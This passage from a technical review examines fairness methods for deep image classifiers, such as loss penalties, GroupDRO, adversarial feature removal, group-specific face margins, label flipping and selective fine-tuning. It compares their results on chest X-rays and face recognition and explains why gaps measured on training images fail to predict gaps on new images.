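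These penalties also need large batches. Padala and Gujar used batches of 500 or 1,000 records, while Cherepanova and colleagues used 56 X-rays. Women make up 39% of the X-ray training set, so if a disease appears in 10% of images, a typical batch contains about two women with the disease, too few to estimate their false negative rate reliably.

The disparate-impact penalty aims at demographic parity. If m(A) and m(B) are the groups' average scores, it is

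−min( m(A)/m(B), m(B)/m(A) ).

Averages of 0.24 and 0.14 give −0.58, and equal averages give −1, the lowest possible value. Like demographic parity, the penalty ignores the true labels. Ratios are also unstable for rare diseases: averages of 0.02 and 0.01 give −0.5, although they differ by only one percentage point. Padala and Gujar prove that two classifiers with nearly identical scores can have very different values on this measure.

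### Matching the groups' scores

Other penalties compare the groups' scores directly. Pfohl, Foryciarz and Shah (2020) developed two for hospital records in *An Empirical Characterization of Fair Machine Learning For Clinical Risk Prediction*. Zhang and colleagues applied them to chest X-rays under the names MeanMatch and MMDMatch. Both add λR to the average loss, where λ is the penalty weight and R measures how much the groups' scores differ.

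For equalized odds, MeanMatch uses

R = sum over labels y and groups g of [mean score(g, y) − mean score(everyone, y)]².

It compares ill people with ill people and healthy people with healthy people, so a difference in disease rates doesn't by itself create a penalty. Pfohl and colleagues calculate R on the logarithm of the score, so a difference between 0.01 and 0.02 counts as much as one between 0.4 and 0.8.

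Equal means can hide different distributions. A group whose ill patients score 0.1 and 0.9 has the same mean score as one whose ill patients both score 0.5. MMDMatch instead compares whole distributions, using a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). A function called a Gaussian kernel rates the similarity of two scores, from 1 if they are identical to nearly 0 if they are far apart. The squared distance is

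average similarity within the group + average similarity within the whole population − 2 × average similarity between the two.

It is zero when the distributions are identical. If this holds for both the ill and the healthy, the groups have the same ROC curve and satisfy equalized odds at every threshold.

Pfohl and colleagues tried ten values of λ between 0.001 and 10. The same value can have a weak effect in one method and a strong effect in another, because the terms it multiplies have different scales. Zhang and colleagues therefore plot each method over its own range of λ.

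### A penalty weight that adjusts itself

Choosing a fixed penalty weight takes trial and error. Padala and Gujar's original method instead uses a Lagrange multiplier, λ, which is a weight that the computer adjusts during training according to how badly the network violates the constraint. For each batch, one step changes the network's parameters to lower the objective, and another changes λ to raise it. The weight grows while the gap exceeds a tolerance that the developer chooses.

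FairALM, by Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020), in *FairALM*, is a variant for deep image classifiers. Let e(A) and e(B) be smooth surrogates for the two groups' error rates, calculated among ill people only if the goal is equal true positive rates. Starting from λ = 0, the computer repeats two steps for each batch:

1. Shift the parameters to reduce overall error + λ[e(A) − e(B)] + η[e(A) + e(B)].
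2. Replace λ with λ + η[e(A) − e(B)].

The setting η controls how quickly λ responds. With η = 0.1, a gap of 0.2 adds 0.02 to λ per batch. While Group A has the higher error, the pressure to close the gap keeps growing. If the gap reverses, λ starts to fall. The last term in step 1 pushes both groups' errors down, but a large enough λ makes the weight on e(B) negative. Training can then lower its objective by adding errors in Group B, as with the equal-loss penalty.

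Because λ is just a number, updating it doesn't require a smooth measure. *Calibrated Data-Dependent Constraints with Exact Satisfaction Guarantees* (2023) describes a version that updates the parameters with a surrogate but updates λ with the real yes/no measure. λ then depends on the gap the developer wants to close.

### Training for the worst-served group

Worst-group methods focus on the group with the higher loss, without requiring equality between groups. The simplest minimises max[L(A), L(B)] at each step. In the four-patient batch, the larger loss is Group B's, at 0.554, so Group A's images have no influence on that step. If Group A's loss becomes the larger one, only Group A's images influence the step. This method has no penalty weight to set.

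*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced GroupDRO, which changes the emphasis on each group more gradually. Each group has a weight w(g), and the weights sum to 1. After each batch, GroupDRO multiplies each weight by e^(ηL(g)), rescales the weights to sum to 1 again, and then updates the model's parameters to reduce the weighted sum of the group losses.

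Suppose both weights start at 0.5 and η is 1. With losses of 0.164 and 0.554, the multipliers are 1.18 and 1.74, and Group B's weight rises to 0.60. If the losses stayed the same for ten batches, that weight would reach 0.98. With a smaller η, it would rise more slowly.

The weights are never negative, so raising a group's loss never directly lowers the objective, whereas it can with the equal-loss penalty. The better-served group may still lose accuracy because training gives it less weight.

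A group can also combine an attribute with a label. Sagawa and colleagues trained a network to predict hair colour on CelebA and divided the images by gender and hair colour. The smallest group, blond men, had 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

Like the equal-loss penalty, GroupDRO has little effect once the network fits every training image. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the network from fitting the images perfectly, either by stopping training early or by strongly penalizing large parameters. For CelebA, they raised the weight of that penalty from the usual 0.0001 to 0.1. They also tried adding C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a tunable constant. This gives extra weight to small groups, which the network is more likely to overfit.

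### Removing the group from the features

Before classifying an image, a network reduces it to a list of numbers called features. Representation methods are meant to remove information about the group from these features, so that any classifier using them will treat groups alike.

An adversary is a second network that predicts the group from the features. The two networks train together. The adversary learns to predict the group as well as it can, while the main network minimises

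diagnosis loss − λ × adversary's loss.

Training thus rewards the main network for using features that help with diagnosis but don't help the adversary make its prediction. *MEDFAIR* (Zong, Yang and Hospedales, 2022), a comparison of fairness methods for medical images, includes three methods from this family.

For faces, Cherepanova and colleagues put a small network on top of features from a trained recogniser. Its penalty is lowest when the adversary assigns a probability of 0.9 to a gender chosen in advance. If that gender is female, the penalty mainly distorts men's features to resemble women's, and α controls how strongly.

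Removing all group information from a classifier's features can also remove diagnostic information. Suppose two groups are the same size, and a disease affects 10% of the first and 30% of the second. Of the people who have the disease, 75% belong to the second group. A feature that perfectly indicates the disease therefore also carries information about the group, so it can't be kept if all group information is removed.

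Any classifier that uses group-free features must say yes equally often in both groups, which is demographic parity. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude that its error rates must then differ between groups if disease rates do. There is one exception. If r is a group's disease rate, its share of yes answers is

r × TPR + (1 − r) × FPR.

When both groups have the same TPR and FPR but different values of r, the shares can be equal only if TPR equals FPR, which means the classifier is no better than guessing.

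Zhang and colleagues avoid this problem by aiming for scores that are independent of group among ill people and among healthy people separately. A perfect classifier meets this requirement, but an imperfect one may still lose useful information. Signs of ageing in bones or arteries, for example, reveal a patient's age group but may also help with diagnosis.

Some methods don't use an adversary. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *On Fairness of Medical Image Classification with Multiple Sensitive Attributes*, keep the features for diagnosis orthogonal to those for sex, age and other attributes. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) learns disease and demographic features separately and reduces the correlation between them. Uncorrelated features can still be related in more complicated ways, so testing whether a new network can predict the group from the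 disease features is a useful check.

### A larger margin for one group of faces

During training, a face recogniser sorts photos by person, choosing among the people in its training set. Each person has a direction in the space of templates, and the network compares a photo's template with that direction using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 for a perfect match and 0 at a right angle.

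Wang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *CosFace*, make this task deliberately harder. For a photo of person y, their loss is

−ln [ e^(s(cos θ(y) − m)) / ( e^(s(cos θ(y) − m)) + sum over other people j of e^(s cos θ(j)) ) ].

Here θ(j) is the angle between the photo and person j's direction, s is a fixed scale (64 in the experiments) and m is the margin. The network subtracts m from the cosine for the right person before comparing it with the others, so the photo has to match its own person better than anyone else by at least m.

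If women's photos are harder to match, a developer can give women a larger margin. Cherepanova and colleagues used 0.75 for women and kept the usual 0.35 for men. Suppose a photo has a cosine of 0.8 with the right person and 0.3 with the only other candidate. With a margin of 0.35, the score for the right person is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45, which is still above 0.3, so the loss is almost zero. With a margin of 0.75, the score drops to 0.8 − 0.75 = 0.05, which is below 0.3, and the loss is about 16. Training therefore keeps pulling photos of the same woman together and pushing other people away long after it would have stopped for a man.

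A margin of 0.75 is demanding because a cosine cannot exceed 1. Even a photo that perfectly matches its own person's direction satisfies the margin only if its cosine with every other person's direction is at most 0.25, which means an angle of about 75 degrees or more. Wang and colleagues found that training failed to converge with margins above 0.45, though they used a different network and training set. Researchers often call m an "angular margin", but here it applies to the cosine, not the angle.

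Wang and Deng (2019) introduced group-specific margins in *Mitigate Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning*. They used different margins for different races and trained a separate program to choose them. The margins are used only during training. Afterwards, the developer discards the list of known people, and the system compares templates directly.

### Resampling and label flipping

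Resampling draws images from each group with equal probability. If Group A supplies 90% of the images and Group B 10%, each Group B image appears nine times as often as each Group A image. Training then minimises the average of the two group losses, so Group B's loss counts for half of the objective instead of a tenth. Zhang and colleagues call this balanced ERM and use it as their main baseline, though they also train a separate model for each group. Their adversarial, MeanMatch and MMDMatch methods also use resampled batches, so all three reduce to balanced ERM when λ is 0. Resampling corrects for a group being rare, but it doesn't correct for its images being harder to classify or penalise a gap between the groups. The network may also memorise the images that resampling repeats.

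Label flipping deliberately corrupts a share of the training labels in the better-served group, and a larger share makes the intervention stronger. For faces, Cherepanova and colleagues relabelled 10%, 30% or 50% of men's photos with the identity of another random man. For X-rays, they reversed the labels of 1%, 5% or 10% of one group's images at each step.

Flipping some of a group's labels is close to levelling down by design, and in medicine it also distorts the risk scores. If a share f of the group's labels is flipped, a patient whose true risk is r appears to have a risk of (1 − 2f)r + f. With 10% flipped, a true risk of 5% appears to be 14%, and a network that learns the corrupted labels well will be badly calibrated for that group. If the network can't tell the groups apart, the harm can also spread to everyone, as it did with the mislabelled mammograms in Stanley and colleagues'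 study.

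## Comparing the gap on training, validation and test images

Training can only penalise the gap on the images it uses, but developers care about the gap on new images. To test how well parity carries over to new images, Cherepanova and colleagues trained chest X-ray and face classifiers with most of the methods described above, and reported results for men and women on training, validation and test images. Parity on the training images rarely carried over to the test images. Where the test gap did shrink, it is often unclear whether the penalty caused the reduction.

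### Chest X-rays

CheXpert has 223,413 images with a recorded sex and age. Cherepanova and colleagues trained on a random 80% of these, validated on the rest, and tested on the 234 separate images that radiologists labelled. Their 121-layer network started from parameters learned on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photos. It scores five findings: an enlarged heart, oedema (fluid in the lungs), consolidation, atelectasis (partly collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs).

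The table gives the mean gap in AUC over the five findings, with the average AUC for men / women in brackets. The penalty weight is 100 for equal loss and 1,000 for the other two penalties.

| Training method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.002 (0.950 / 0.953) | 0.007 (0.753 / 0.753) | 0.047 (0.816 / 0.781) |
| Equal-loss penalty | 0.003 (0.907 / 0.907) | 0.005 (0.769 / 0.770) | 0.028 (0.847 / 0.843) |
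| Equalized-odds penalty | 0.002 (0.954 / 0.956) | 0.007 (0.739 / 0.742) | 0.087 (0.786 / 0.761) |
| Disparate-impact penalty | 0.004 (0.948 / 0.946) | 0.011 (0.731 / 0.731) | 0.076 (0.817 / 0.765) |
| Larger group loss only (max-min) | 0.052 (0.958 / 0.906) | 0.008 (0.758 / 0.762) | 0.049 (0.840 / 0.840) |

The study calculates each mean gap by averaging the absolute differences between men's and women's AUC across the five findings. The result can be larger than the difference between the two averages in brackets. Under standard training, men have the higher test AUC for four findings, by 0.027, 0.024, 0.088 and 0.068, and women have the higher AUC for pleural effusion, by 0.030. The mean gap is therefore 0.047, while the difference between the averages is only 0.816 − 0.781 = 0.035, because women's higher AUC for pleural effusion offsets part of the men's advantage.

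In the last row, the gaps cancel completely. Men do better on two findings, by 0.057 and 0.065, and women do better on the other three, by 0.018, 0.068 and 0.036. Both sexes average 0.840, so a paper that gave only the averages would appear to show perfect parity. The mean of absolute gaps can instead overstate the disparity, because chance differences never cancel in it. It is above zero even for a classifier with no real gap, and it tends to grow as the test set gets smaller.

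Under standard training, the mean gap was 0.002 on training images, 0.007 on validation images and 0.047 on test images. These results don't support attributing the whole increase to overfitting. Between training and validation images, average AUC fell by about 0.2 for both sexes and the gap barely widened, so overfitting affected men and women about equally. Nearly all the widening came between the validation and test images, neither of which the network had used to fit its parameters. Chance could explain much of this widening because the test set is small. The labels also come from different sources, with radiologists labelling the test images and software labelling the validation images.

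The equalized-odds penalty gave a mean test gap of 0.087, almost twice that of standard training, and lowered average AUC for both sexes. On the training images, the gap was 0.002, the same as before. The disparate-impact penalty also widened the test gap, mostly by reducing performance for women.

The equal-loss penalty is the exception: it cut the mean test gap to 0.028 and raised average test AUC for both sexes, though it widened the differences between age groups. Most of the rise in AUC came from atelectasis, where men's test AUC went from 0.637 to 0.863 and women's from 0.570 to 0.855. On the much larger validation set, atelectasis AUC rose by only about 0.04. Across the other four findings, men's average test AUC fell by 0.018, women's rose by 0.006, and the mean gap shrank only from about 0.04 to about 0.03.

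Some of the improvement may be real, but it looks more like reduced overfitting than a gain for women at men's expense. With the penalty, AUC fell on the training images and rose slightly on the validation images for both sexes. Raising the penalty weight to 1,000 undid the benefit. Test AUC was then 0.794 for men and 0.767 for women, and the mean test gap was 0.069.

The table also doesn't show the best results these penalties can give. Cherepanova and colleagues say that their main results use the "best" weight for each penalty, but they don't say which images or measure they used to pick it. They report 1,000 as the best weight for the disparate-impact penalty, yet a weight of 100 gave higher average AUC for both sexes and a smaller mean gap on all three sets of images. For equalized odds, a weight of 100 gave a test gap of 0.062 instead of 0.087, though with lower AUC.

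#### Held-out penalties and flipped labels

To avoid the near-zero errors on training images, Cherepanova and colleagues repeated the X-ray experiment with each penalty calculated on the validation images. The mean test gap was 0.062 for equal loss, 0.091 for equalized odds and 0.054 for disparate impact, all wider than under standard training. Even on the validation images, the gap in AUC rose slightly, from 0.007 to between 0.008 and 0.010. This suggests that the penalties were poor measures of the AUC gap, since overfitting to a good measure would have narrowed the gap on those images.

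Label flipping did no better. Men's average test AUC fell in all six runs, women's fell in five, and no run had a smaller mean gap than standard training. The drop in AUC also didn't grow with the number of flipped labels. Flipping 1% of women's labels lowered men's test AUC to 0.700, while flipping 10% lowered it only to 0.754. However, the runs also differed in batch size, with some using 200 images instead of 56.

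### Faces

Cherepanova and colleagues trained two face-identification networks on CelebA, ResNet-18 (18 layers) and ResNet-152 (152 layers). The training set has 9,177 people, 56% of them women. The validation set has three other photos of each person in the training set who had more than six photos. The test set has 487 men and 513 women, none of whom are in the training set. Both networks recognised men more accurately than women, even though women were the majority and had more gallery photos on average.

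The next table gives men's lead in percentage points, with accuracy in percent for men / women in brackets.

| Network and method | Training images | Validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, standard | 3.0 (97.7 / 94.7) | 7.3 (84.4 / 77.1) | 4.6 (93.2 / 88.6) |
| ResNet-18, equal loss, α = 0.5 | −0.5 (79.7 / 80.2) | 5.6 (80.6 / 75.0) | 4.3 (93.4 / 89.1) |
| ResNet-18, equal loss, α = 1 | −1.3 (32.8 / 34.1) | 5.6 (69.4 / 63.8) | 4.0 (90.9 / 86.9) |
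| ResNet-18, equal loss, α = 3 | 0 (0 / 0) | 0.1 (0.8 / 0.7) | 1.2 (7.1 / 5.9) |
| ResNet-18, 30% of men's labels flipped | −16.2 (73.6 / 89.8) | 2.1 (78.2 / 76.1) | 3.0 (92.4 / 89.4) |
| ResNet-152, standard | 1.1 (99.3 / 98.2) | 6.3 (89.0 / 82.7) | 4.2 (94.9 / 90.7) |
| ResNet-152, larger margin for women | 0.4 (99.3 / 98.9) | 1.4 (87.5 / 86.1) | 8.1 (93.8 / 85.7) |
| ResNet-152, 30% of men's labels flipped | −11.6 (84.8 / 96.4) | 1.9 (85.3 / 83.4) | 3.1 (94.9 / 91.8) |

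The network classifies each training image as one of 9,177 people, but for validation and test images the system searches for the closest photo instead. Test accuracy is higher than validation accuracy, probably because the test search covers only 1,000 people. A change in the gap between columns therefore reflects both overfitting and the change of task, so it is safer to compare methods within a column.

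With a weight of 0.5, the equal-loss penalty removed the gap on the training images but lowered accuracy there by 18 points for men and 14.5 for women. On the test images, the gap only fell from 4.6 to 4.3 points, and accuracy rose slightly for both sexes. Training on whichever sex had the larger loss gave nearly the same result, with 78.0% accuracy for both sexes on the training images and a gap of 4.2 points on the test images.

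Stronger penalties reduced the network's accuracy. At a penalty weight of 3, it correctly identified just 7.1% of men's photos and 5.9% of women's. The test gap was only 1.2 points, so someone who saw only the gap would pick this network as the fairest.

Cherepanova and colleagues attributed the penalty's failure to overfitting. They first checked whether the network had reached parity in its list of known people, which isn't used in the test. When they used that list to name the people in the validation photos, the penalty didn't make accuracy more equal either.

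#### New photos and new people

The larger margin for women failed in a different way. It narrowed the gap on validation photos, which the networks hadn't trained on, but the gap widened on the test set. With ResNet-152, the validation gap fell from 6.3 to 1.4 points, mostly because women's accuracy rose. On the test set, women's accuracy fell from 90.7% to 85.7%, and the gap grew from 4.2 to 8.1 points. With ResNet-18, the validation gap fell from 7.3 to 3.9 points, while the test gap grew from 4.6 to 5.6.

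The validation set contained new photos of people in the training set. For women in the validation set, the average angle between the templates of a woman's photos and her average template fell from 35.6 to 27.5 degrees, so her photos became easier to group together. For women in the test set, who were not in the training set, that angle rose from 48.3 to 50.0 degrees, and the angle to the nearest other person fell from 69.1 to 67.0 degrees. The network had learned to separate the women it trained on, and this made it slightly worse at separating others. A validation set for face recognition therefore needs new people, unless the system will only be used on people in its training set.

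#### Other methods on faces

When Cherepanova and colleagues calculated the equal-loss penalty on held-out photos, a weight of 0.5 reduced the test gap from 4.8 to 4.3 points, while a weight of 1 widened it to 6.0 and lowered accuracy for both sexes. They write that test parity got worse whenever they calculated a penalty on held-out photos, but their result for the 0.5 weight contradicts this.

Removing gender from the features reduced the gap only by making men's results worse. With ResNet-152, the strongest version of this method distorted men's features until the adversary could predict gender no better than by labelling everyone a woman. Test accuracy fell from 94.1% to 87.7% for men and from 89.5% to 85.9% for women, narrowing the gap from 4.6 to 1.8 points. Distorting women's features instead of men's widened the gap to 8.4 points.

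Label flipping, the crudest method, gave the best results. With 30% of men's labels flipped, ResNet-152 kept its test accuracy of 94.9% for men and improved from 90.7% to 91.8% for women. ResNet-18 gained 0.8 points for women and lost 0.8 for men. Cherepanova and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. Wrong labels may keep the network from memorising men's photos, but then flipping should also have helped on X-rays, and it didn't. In these runs, accuracy was 12 to 16 points higher for women on the training images but still about 3 points higher for men on the test images, so anyone relying on the training gap would have been wrong about which group did better.

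### Why training images hide the gap

Zietlow and colleagues explain why we can learn so little from parity on training images by splitting a classifier's expected error on an image into noise, bias and variance. If we trained the same kind of network many times, each time on a different random sample of images, and showed all the networks one new X-ray, the main prediction for a yes/no question would be the answer that most of them gave.

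- Noise, N, is the error that remains even for the best possible answer, because the labels for such an image disagree.
- Bias, B, is 1 if the main prediction differs from the best possible answer, and 0 otherwise.
- Variance, V, is the share of networks that disagree with the main prediction.

Suppose the patient is ill and the label is certain. If 8 of 10 networks answer "ill", the main prediction is right, the bias is 0 and the variance is 0.2, which is also the expected error. If only 3 of 10 answer "ill", the main prediction is wrong, so the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.3. Here the dissenting networks are the correct ones, so the variance reduces the error, to 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. The general formula for an image x is

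error(x) = c₁(x)N(x) + B(x) + c₂(x)V(x).

The multiplier c₂ is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second, and c₁ does a similar job for the noise. Averaging each term over the people in a group, with the multipliers included, gives the expected gap in error between groups A and B:

gap = |(N(A) + B(A) + V(A)) − (N(B) + B(B) + V(B))|.

For a model with few parameters, noise and bias are much larger than variance. The model makes similar mistakes on training images and new ones, so its training errors give a good estimate of the gap. A penalty on those errors then has a fair chance of working on new people, and many of these methods became well regarded because they worked on such models.

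Deep image classifiers are different. Zietlow and colleagues set the noise to zero because most image collections have one label per image, so the labels can't disagree. They also set the bias to about zero because a deep network can fit any set of labels. That leaves

gap ≈ |V(A) − V(B)|,

the difference in how badly the network generalises to the two groups. Errors on the training images, which are close to zero for everyone, contain almost no information about this difference.

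The argument is weakest where it infers zero bias from zero training error. If all the networks learn from one hospital's X-rays, they may all make the same mistake on an unusual patient, and a shared mistake counts as bias even when each network fits its own training images perfectly. The warning about training images still holds, because they wouldn't reveal shared mistakes either. But the remedy changes, because adding more images of the same kind reduces variance but may not correct shared mistakes.

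As Zietlow and colleagues point out, the analysis covers only parity measures that a perfect classifier satisfies. A penalty for demographic parity stays active even on images that the network fits perfectly, if disease rates differ between the groups. The analysis also does not fully explain the face results. With a penalty weight of 0.5, ResNet-18 still misclassified about 20% of its training photos, which left many errors for the penalty to act on. The penalty equalised these errors between the groups, but the test gap hardly changed.

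#### Methods that ignored held-out errors

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, point to another finding by Zietlow and colleagues, whose paper Russell also co-wrote. All the published computer-vision methods they analysed aimed to equalise some kind of error rate, but none used held-out data to measure that rate.

Many of the methods nevertheless narrowed the gap on new images. Mittelstadt and colleagues think this is probably because the classifiers got worse in general. A method can make a classifier worse in many ways, such as adding noise to training or stopping training early. A classifier that is close to guessing has similar error rates in every group.

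Using held-out images is not enough by itself, as the failed held-out penalties show. Once training adjusts millions of parameters to reduce a penalty on held-out images, those images become a second training set. Whether the penalty works depends partly on how freely the network can fit them, and three later methods restrict that freedom in different ways.

### Retraining only the last layer

Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023) replied directly to Cherepanova and colleagues in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*. They train a ResNet-18 in the standard way, then freeze every layer except the last, replace that layer with a new one, and train it with a fairness penalty. The last layer has only about a thousand of the network's roughly 11 million parameters, so it has far less room to overfit.

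This can work only if the frozen layers already contain what the last layer needs. To check, Mao and colleagues took a network that predicts whether a person in CelebA is blond. Its accuracy on the test photos was 94.6% on average but 26.8% for the worst combination of sex and hair colour. They then cut the hair out of training photos, placed it on a grey background and retrained the last layer on 428 of these pictures. On the other 28,872, accuracy for the worst combination was 86.3%. The network had evidently learned what blond hair looks like. However, this test was easier because the pictures came from photos in the network's original training set.

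The main experiment uses 6,276 photos, with equal numbers of blond men, blond women, non-blond men and non-blond women. The table shows averages over 20 runs. The gap is the difference between men and women in true positive rate or in false positive rate, whichever is larger.

| Training | Weighted accuracy, test | Gap, training | Gap, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network, with penalty | 0.914 | 0.000 | 0.499 |
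| Last layer, unbalanced photos, no penalty | 0.913 | 0.308 | 0.327 |
| Last layer, balanced photos, no penalty | 0.908 | 0.100 | 0.207 |
| Last layer, unbalanced photos, with penalty | 0.901 | 0.177 | 0.153 |
| Last layer, balanced photos, with penalty | 0.892 | 0.031 | 0.107 |

The first row is the clearest example of the problem in this literature, with no gap on the training photos and a gap of about 50 points on the test photos. Retraining only the last layer brings the training gap much closer to the test gap, even without a penalty. Balancing the photos and adding the penalty then narrow the test gap further, but lower accuracy by about two points.

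When Mao and colleagues trained for max-min fairness instead, the worst-served combination's test accuracy rose from 39.3% when they trained the whole network to 80.3% when they trained only the last layer on balanced photos. Because that combination gained, this was not levelling down, although weighted accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.8%.

On UTKFace, where the task was telling people over 35 from younger ones, the same method cut the test gap from 0.141 to 0.026. Weighted accuracy fell from 0.804 to 0.781 and AUC from 0.892 to 0.863. The penalty improved parity on both datasets with a modest loss of performance.

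The evidence has limits. The experiments predict attributes (hair colour and age), so they don't address the failure of face identification on new people. The true positive rate for men is based on only the 180 blond men in CelebA's test set. The balanced set includes all 182 blond men from the validation set, so validation results are no longer an independent check, although the test photos remain separate. There may also be nothing special about the last layer. In a further experiment, retraining an early block of layers gave a smaller gap than retraining the last layer (0.071 vs 0.109) and higher accuracy (0.903 vs 0.863).

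### Choosing which parts to train by their validation results

Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues (2023), in *FairTune*, use no penalty at all. They start with a network trained on ImageNet and adapt it to medical images, but allow only some of its parts to change. The network is a vision transformer with 12 blocks, each made up of three parts, so there are 36 parts to train or freeze. The search repeats three steps:

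1. Choose which of the 36 parts to train, and a learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment is.
2. Train those parts on the training images in the standard way.
3. Measure the AUC of the worst-served group on the validation images, and use the result to guide the next choice.

At the end, the developer keeps the version with the highest worst-group validation AUC. The validation images influence only 36 on/off choices and one number, whereas the held-out penalty of Cherepanova and colleagues could influence every parameter. The search can still overfit the validation set if it tries enough combinations, but far less easily. It also optimizes AUC directly rather than through a surrogate, because it doesn't need to calculate how a small change in each parameter would affect AUC.

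Dutt and colleagues also directly illustrate the argument about variance. On Papila, a small dataset of photos of the back of the eye, ordinary fine-tuning reached almost perfect AUC for both groups on the training images, and a gap between the groups appeared only on the validation images.

They compared FairTune with ordinary fine-tuning of the whole network on 14 combinations of dataset and attribute. Average test AUC rose from 79.9% to 85.7%, worst-group AUC rose from 76.7% to 83.1%, and the average gap fell from 4.6 to 3.6 percentage points. Worst-group AUC improved in all 14 cases. The gap widened in 4 of them, including sex on CheXpert:

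| CheXpert test images | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | Gap in AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.8% | 84.1% | 2.3 points |
| Sex, FairTune | 88.2% | 86.5% | 3.2 points |
| Age, ordinary fine-tuning | 85.5% | 82.3% | 5.9 points |
| Age, FairTune | 87.5% | 83.8% | 5.0 points |

FairTune widened the AUC gap between the sexes on CheXpert, but only because the worse-served sex gained 2.4 points and the other gained slightly more, so few patients would prefer the original classifier.

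Dutt and colleagues also ran the search on five of the datasets with overall AUC as its goal. This raised worst-group test AUC from 75.1% with ordinary fine-tuning to 80.4%, and aiming at the worst-served group raised it further to 82.2%. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from a better choice of what to train, which helped everyone, and the rest came from aiming at the worst-served group. On one collection of skin photos, the search took 48 hours on a graphics processor, compared with 14 hours for ordinary fine-tuning with a tuned learning rate, so part of its advantage may come from trying more options.

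### Adjusting each parameter by a different amount

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SWiFT*, let almost every parameter change, but not equally. Their method starts with a trained classifier and a smaller set of images with equal numbers from each group. For every parameter, it estimates how strongly a small change would affect an equalized-odds penalty and how strongly it would affect the classification loss. The estimate is the square of the slope, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 within each layer. If I(b) is the result for the penalty and I(l) the result for the loss, the parameter's mask value is

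M = tanh( I(b) / I(l) ),

where tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. A parameter that matters twice as much for the penalty as for the loss gets M = 0.96, and one that matters a tenth as much gets M = 0.10. Training multiplies each parameter's adjustment by M, so it mostly changes parameters that affect the gap and have little effect on accuracy.

The method has two stages. The first adjusts every layer except the last, mainly to reduce the penalty. The second sets to zero the last-layer parameters whose mask values are above average, then retrains that layer mainly for accuracy. For X-rays, each stage lasts 10 passes through the images, a tenth as many as the original training.

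Yan and colleagues trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR to tell X-rays showing a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) from those with no finding. For the age experiments, the balanced set had 10,360 validation images, half from patients over 65. The test images came from CheXpert and a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) collection.

| Age groups: network and test images | AUC before → after | Equalized-odds gap before → after |
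|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.871 → 0.873 | 0.051 → 0.025 |
| ResNet-50, NIH | 0.785 → 0.792 | 0.078 → 0.062 |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.880 → 0.879 | 0.048 → 0.042 |
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 0.803 → 0.804 | 0.065 → 0.058 |

The gap narrowed in every row with almost no change in AUC. The narrowing was clearly larger than the spread between the five training runs (around 0.01 to 0.02) only in the first row. The gaps for sex were already small, and three of the four shrank slightly.

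The study also compared the method with earlier ones on the same images. With ResNet-50 on CheXpert, fine-tuning the whole network with a penalty narrowed the age gap slightly, from 0.051 to 0.045, and lowered AUC from 0.871 to 0.865. Retraining only the last layer widened the gap to 0.056, so the large improvement that Mao and colleagues found for blond hair did not recur for age on chest X-rays. Yan and colleagues suggest that retraining the last layer works only when the earlier layers have already separated signs of disease from signs of group membership.

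The largest improvement in AUC was on skin photos. A ResNet-50 that separates melanoma from other lesions had an AUC of 0.586 on Fitzpatrick-17k, a collection of photos labelled by skin type. SWiFT raised the AUC to 0.668, which is still poor, and reduced the equalized-odds gap between light and dark skin from 0.159 to 0.096.

The two most striking results, for age on CheXpert and skin tone on Fitzpatrick-17k, come from test sets that were also used for tuning. Yan and colleagues chose the number of fine-tuning passes by looking at how AUC and the gap changed on these two collections. The results on NIH and on DDI, another set of skin photos, don't have this problem. On DDI, AUC rose from 0.601 to 0.625 and the gap fell from 0.113 to 0.064, though the gap varied by about 0.03 between runs.

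## Finding out which groups lose accuracy

Papers on fairness methods usually report overall accuracy or AUC together with the gap between groups, as the SWiFT comparison does. Two classifiers can match on both numbers and still produce very different results for patients. In an invented example, a hospital tests 1,000 people from each of two groups, and 200 people in each group are ill.

| | Ill people missed, A / B | False alarms, A / B | Overall accuracy | Gap in true positive rate |
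|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 20 / 60 | 80 / 80 | 88% | 20 points |
| First parity method | 60 / 70 | 80 / 70 | 86% | 5 points |
| Second parity method | 20 / 30 | 80 / 150 | 86% | 5 points |

Both parity methods cut the gap from 20 points to 5 and lower accuracy by 2 points. But the first method misses 50 more ill people than standard training and spares only 10 people a false alarm. The second finds 30 more ill people in Group B but also causes 70 more false alarms there. A screening programme might accept the second method but would have little reason to accept the first.

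Adding each group's accuracy would not be enough here. Group B's accuracy stays at 86% under the first method and falls to 82% under the second, so a reader comparing accuracy alone would choose the method that misses more of Group B's ill people. A useful table gives each group's true and false positive rates before and after the change, and the number of ill and healthy people behind each rate. Each group's AUC also helps show whether the classifier has become better or worse at ranking patients, or only the effective threshold has moved.

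If there are two groups of known size, readers can work out each group's accuracy from the overall accuracy and the accuracy gap. The accuracy of the group with higher accuracy is the overall accuracy plus the gap times the other group's share of the people tested. For example, if the groups are equal in size, the overall accuracy is 88% and the gap is 4 points, the two accuracies are 90% and 86%. This doesn't work for AUC, because pooled AUC isn't an average of the groups' AUCs.

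### Chest X-rays

Zhang and colleagues compared standard training with nine alternatives and reported results for each group. They trained separate classifiers for "no finding", pneumothorax and fracture on both MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and compared patients by sex, age (four bands) and race (White, Black or other).

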